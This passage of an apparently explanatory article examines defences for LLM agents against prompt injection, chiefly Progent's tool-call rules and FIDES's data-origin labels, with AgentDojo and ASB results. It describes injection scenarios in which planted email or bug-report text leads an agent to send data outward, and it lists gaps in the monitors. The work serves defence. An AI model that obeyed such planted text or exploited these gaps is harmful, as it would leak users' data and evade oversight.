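allow send_email when { to in ["priya@example.com", "tom@example.com"] }
```

Progent checks each call in the same way:

1. It finds the rules for the tool that the agent wants to call.
2. It tests the rules that forbid something first, then those that allow something. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the matter.
3. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.
4. After blocking a call, it normally returns an error message as the tool result, so the agent can try something else and finish the task.

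If a bug report leads the agent to try to mail the code to a third address, Progent blocks the call because no rule matches it. But if the report says "the same text appears in the installer, please check there too", the agent can check the installer as long as another rule lets it search any folder. Under a fixed plan, the agent could do this only if the plan already included that search.

The mail rule resembles a sudoers rule that states a program's arguments, except that Progent checks each value in its own field, whereas sudo checks the arguments as one joined string. A condition on one field doesn't restrict the others, so if `send_email` also has a field for sending copies, the rule has to limit that field too.

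### Rules that change during a task

Writing new rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes them using only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any untrusted text.

Sometimes the user's request doesn't contain enough information to set all the rules in advance. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read other emails and post on Slack. The model therefore proposes new rules as the agent learns more, and a stranger's text can mislead the model when it does so.

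Progent deals with this by comparing the old policy, P, with the proposed one, P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the new policy is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one refused. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Removing Tom from the mail rule is a narrowing, and adding a third address is an expansion. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

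A misled model therefore can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed, although it could remove one that the task requires. The solver can't determine whether the user would want an expansion. In the paper's example, Alice's legitimate request to use Slack and a stranger's planted request to forward the inbox both arrive as text in an email, and whoever approves expansions has to tell them apart.

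### How Progent performed under attack

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand reduced the rate to zero.

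The 1.0% figure depended on GPT-4o rarely proposing a harmful expansion, because the researchers had set Progent to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. It therefore doesn't measure the protection that the solver provides. When the initial rules stayed unchanged throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address.

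Narisetty and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks against the model that updates the rules, again approving every expansion. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, to between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They work for LaunchSafe, which bases its security tools on the same approach. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, ran everything three times, and wrote one adaptive attack. The table gives the averages.

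| | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no defence | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded, Progent | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded, Progent | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, no defence | 31.9% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 45.2% |
| User tasks completed under attack, Progent | 31.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% | 27.1% |

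The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. The researchers suspect that wording aimed at the rule-writing model was less effective on the agent, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The workspace results also don't test Progent, because the model never followed a planted instruction there, even without a defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same tasks, so results might differ on other tasks.

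Nasr and colleagues had defeated most of twelve earlier defences with adaptive attacks, but this defence held. Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that this is consistent with a deterministic check being harder to defeat, since one hand-written attack on one weak model can't establish it. They did not try a program-optimised attack, or one that used only calls the rules already allowed.

Rules derived from a user's task can allow a harmful call or block a necessary one, and in this test the second error was larger. Progent prevented about 22 successful attacks per hundred attempts, but the agent also completed about 18 fewer user tasks per hundred and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A better model should write better rules, since Shi and colleagues found that the agent stayed about as useful as before when GPT-4o wrote them. But Narisetty and colleagues report that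 Progent also had trouble assigning the right policies on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, and blocked legitimate work.

Progent can add protection to a model that already resists injection. In tests by Shi and colleagues, adding Progent lowered the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta SecAlign.

### Labels that record where data came from

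The mail rule works because the user named the recipients. Often a tool call needs a value from somewhere else, such as the amount on a bill or the address of an engineer named in a bug report. A rule can then check only the value's form, so it doesn't catch a wrong value in the right form.

Command-line allowlists have the same weakness, because an argument list doesn't record where its strings came from. Information-flow control, which CaMeL also uses, records the origin of data in labels that stay with it as programs copy and combine it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the technique to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work.

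FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label specifies who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read it.

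Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Two rules do most of the work:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The policy can treat each argument separately. For example, it can require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source while allowing the message to contain untrusted text from a web search. It can then accept an email address that the user typed but reject the same address if it came from a stranger's message. An allowlist that checks only the address can't distinguish these cases.

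Confidentiality labels can also catch mistakes when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about sales. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. Once the agent has read both, its reply has the label

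{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. Marco is a legitimate recipient, and a rule that checked only the address would have allowed the message. If Priya had copied Marco into the original email, the agent could have replied on its own.

### Keeping the agent's context trusted

Once a model reads an untrusted email, nobody can tell which of its later decisions the email influenced, so FIDES has to treat all of them as untrusted. Without a workaround, an agent that had read one untrusted email couldn't take any consequential action for the rest of the task.

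FIDES therefore uses the Dual LLM pattern to hide only untrusted values from the main model, which might receive an email's date but not its text.

The label on each answer from the quarantined model includes the answer's type, because a short answer gives an attacker less room than free text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no when asked if there is a request, and the main model is allowed to see that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a hidden variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. A stranger can still cause an unwanted event by asking for a meeting, but can't make the agent send a payment instead.

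Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The checks also prevented every attack on an ordinary agent with labels, but that agent completed far fewer tasks. The next table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack.

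| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, hiding untrusted text recovered 16 of the 40 percentage points lost to the checks. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment described in the file. The README poses the same problem.

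The perfect security result has two limits. First, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a developer labelling real data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Second, for payments and similar actions, the tested policy checked the decision to make the call but not the labels on its arguments. A payment could therefore go ahead with an untrusted account number, as long as untrusted text hadn't influenced the decision to pay. This makes the result weak evidence about the wrong-value attacks that Choi and colleagues later used against CaMeL. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy on arguments, but that would block more ordinary tasks.

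FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so it leaves side channels open, such as the order in which an agent calls its tools. Costa and colleagues accept this because closing these channels would essentially mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after reading something private.

### Who writes the rules

A monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, including a bad one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that existing systems generally have a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, and no one validates the result. Ideally, the rules would match the user's words for every possible action. No program can fully check this, because people don't define terms such as "sensitive data", whose meaning depends on the situation. A person can write the rules instead, but would then have to foresee those situations.

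Progent lets an organisation's staff write fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending mail outside the company, and the model writes the rest. Progent applies the fixed rules first, so the model's rules can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid.

Broad rules have the same problem as sudo rules that list only a program's name. If a rule allows mail to anyone at the company, a planted sentence could lead the agent to send the salary records to the whole staff. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires. A general tool, such as one that runs any command, is especially hard to cover because permission to use it includes everything the command line can do. Rules on tool calls therefore depend on narrow tools, like the search wrapper that builds its own argument list.

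An agent's purpose can also come from the organisation that deploys it. The Microsoft paper *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a profile of each agent from company policies, a description of the agent's role and its developer's configuration. The system judges the user's request against this profile, so it doesn't use the request to build the profile. For example, a request to analyse an injection attack may suit a security assistant but not a travel planner.

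A model sorted 887 example requests for 35 agents into four classes: legitimate, outside the agent's purpose, abusive and malicious. With the profile, the average F1 score over the four classes rose from 45% to 79%, and the score for requests outside the agent's purpose rose from 8% to 76%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, so it doesn't show which the profile reduced more. The profile could help someone write tighter rules, but a model does the classifying, so an attacker may be able to mislead it in a way that a fixed rule would prevent.

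### Missing and misleading labels

Label-based checks depend on someone assigning the right label when data enters the system. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. An undated Microsoft documentation page describes the opposite default for integrity, where unlabelled tool output is untrusted, so developers should check the setting in their own version.

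The documented default is safer only for integrity. Both pages give "public" as the default for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the confidentiality check may let the agent post their contents publicly. Making "private" the default would prevent this, but would also block harmless output until someone labelled it.

A label can also be wrong because the system assigns it based on where the text is stored. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's tool server, which marks material from public projects as untrusted and material from private projects as trusted. If a support worker copies a customer's bug report into a private project, the server labels the customer's text as trusted. Text that a user pastes into a request can cause the same problem. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted, and a model writing rules for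 Progent may treat every address in a pasted email thread as one the user named.

Another weakness is that some monitors don't cover every tool. GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for these labels, but its built-in policies cover only some tools from one server. When Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program between an unmodified agent and its tools, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent. Both fail Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every action, however good their rules are.

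Labels can also become too strict. When a model reads material from many sources, its output inherits all their restrictions. In a long task, almost everything may end up labeled as untrusted and readable by almost nobody, so the labels no longer help separate safe actions from unsafe ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each source influenced an output, but that remains a research problem.

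The paper also considers controlled exceptions, in which a policy treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, a policy might let an agent follow the installation steps in a README that has a valid digital signature from a known publisher. But a signature proves only who wrote the file, and the publisher's instructions could still be mistaken or harmful, so the monitor would have to keep checking each step.
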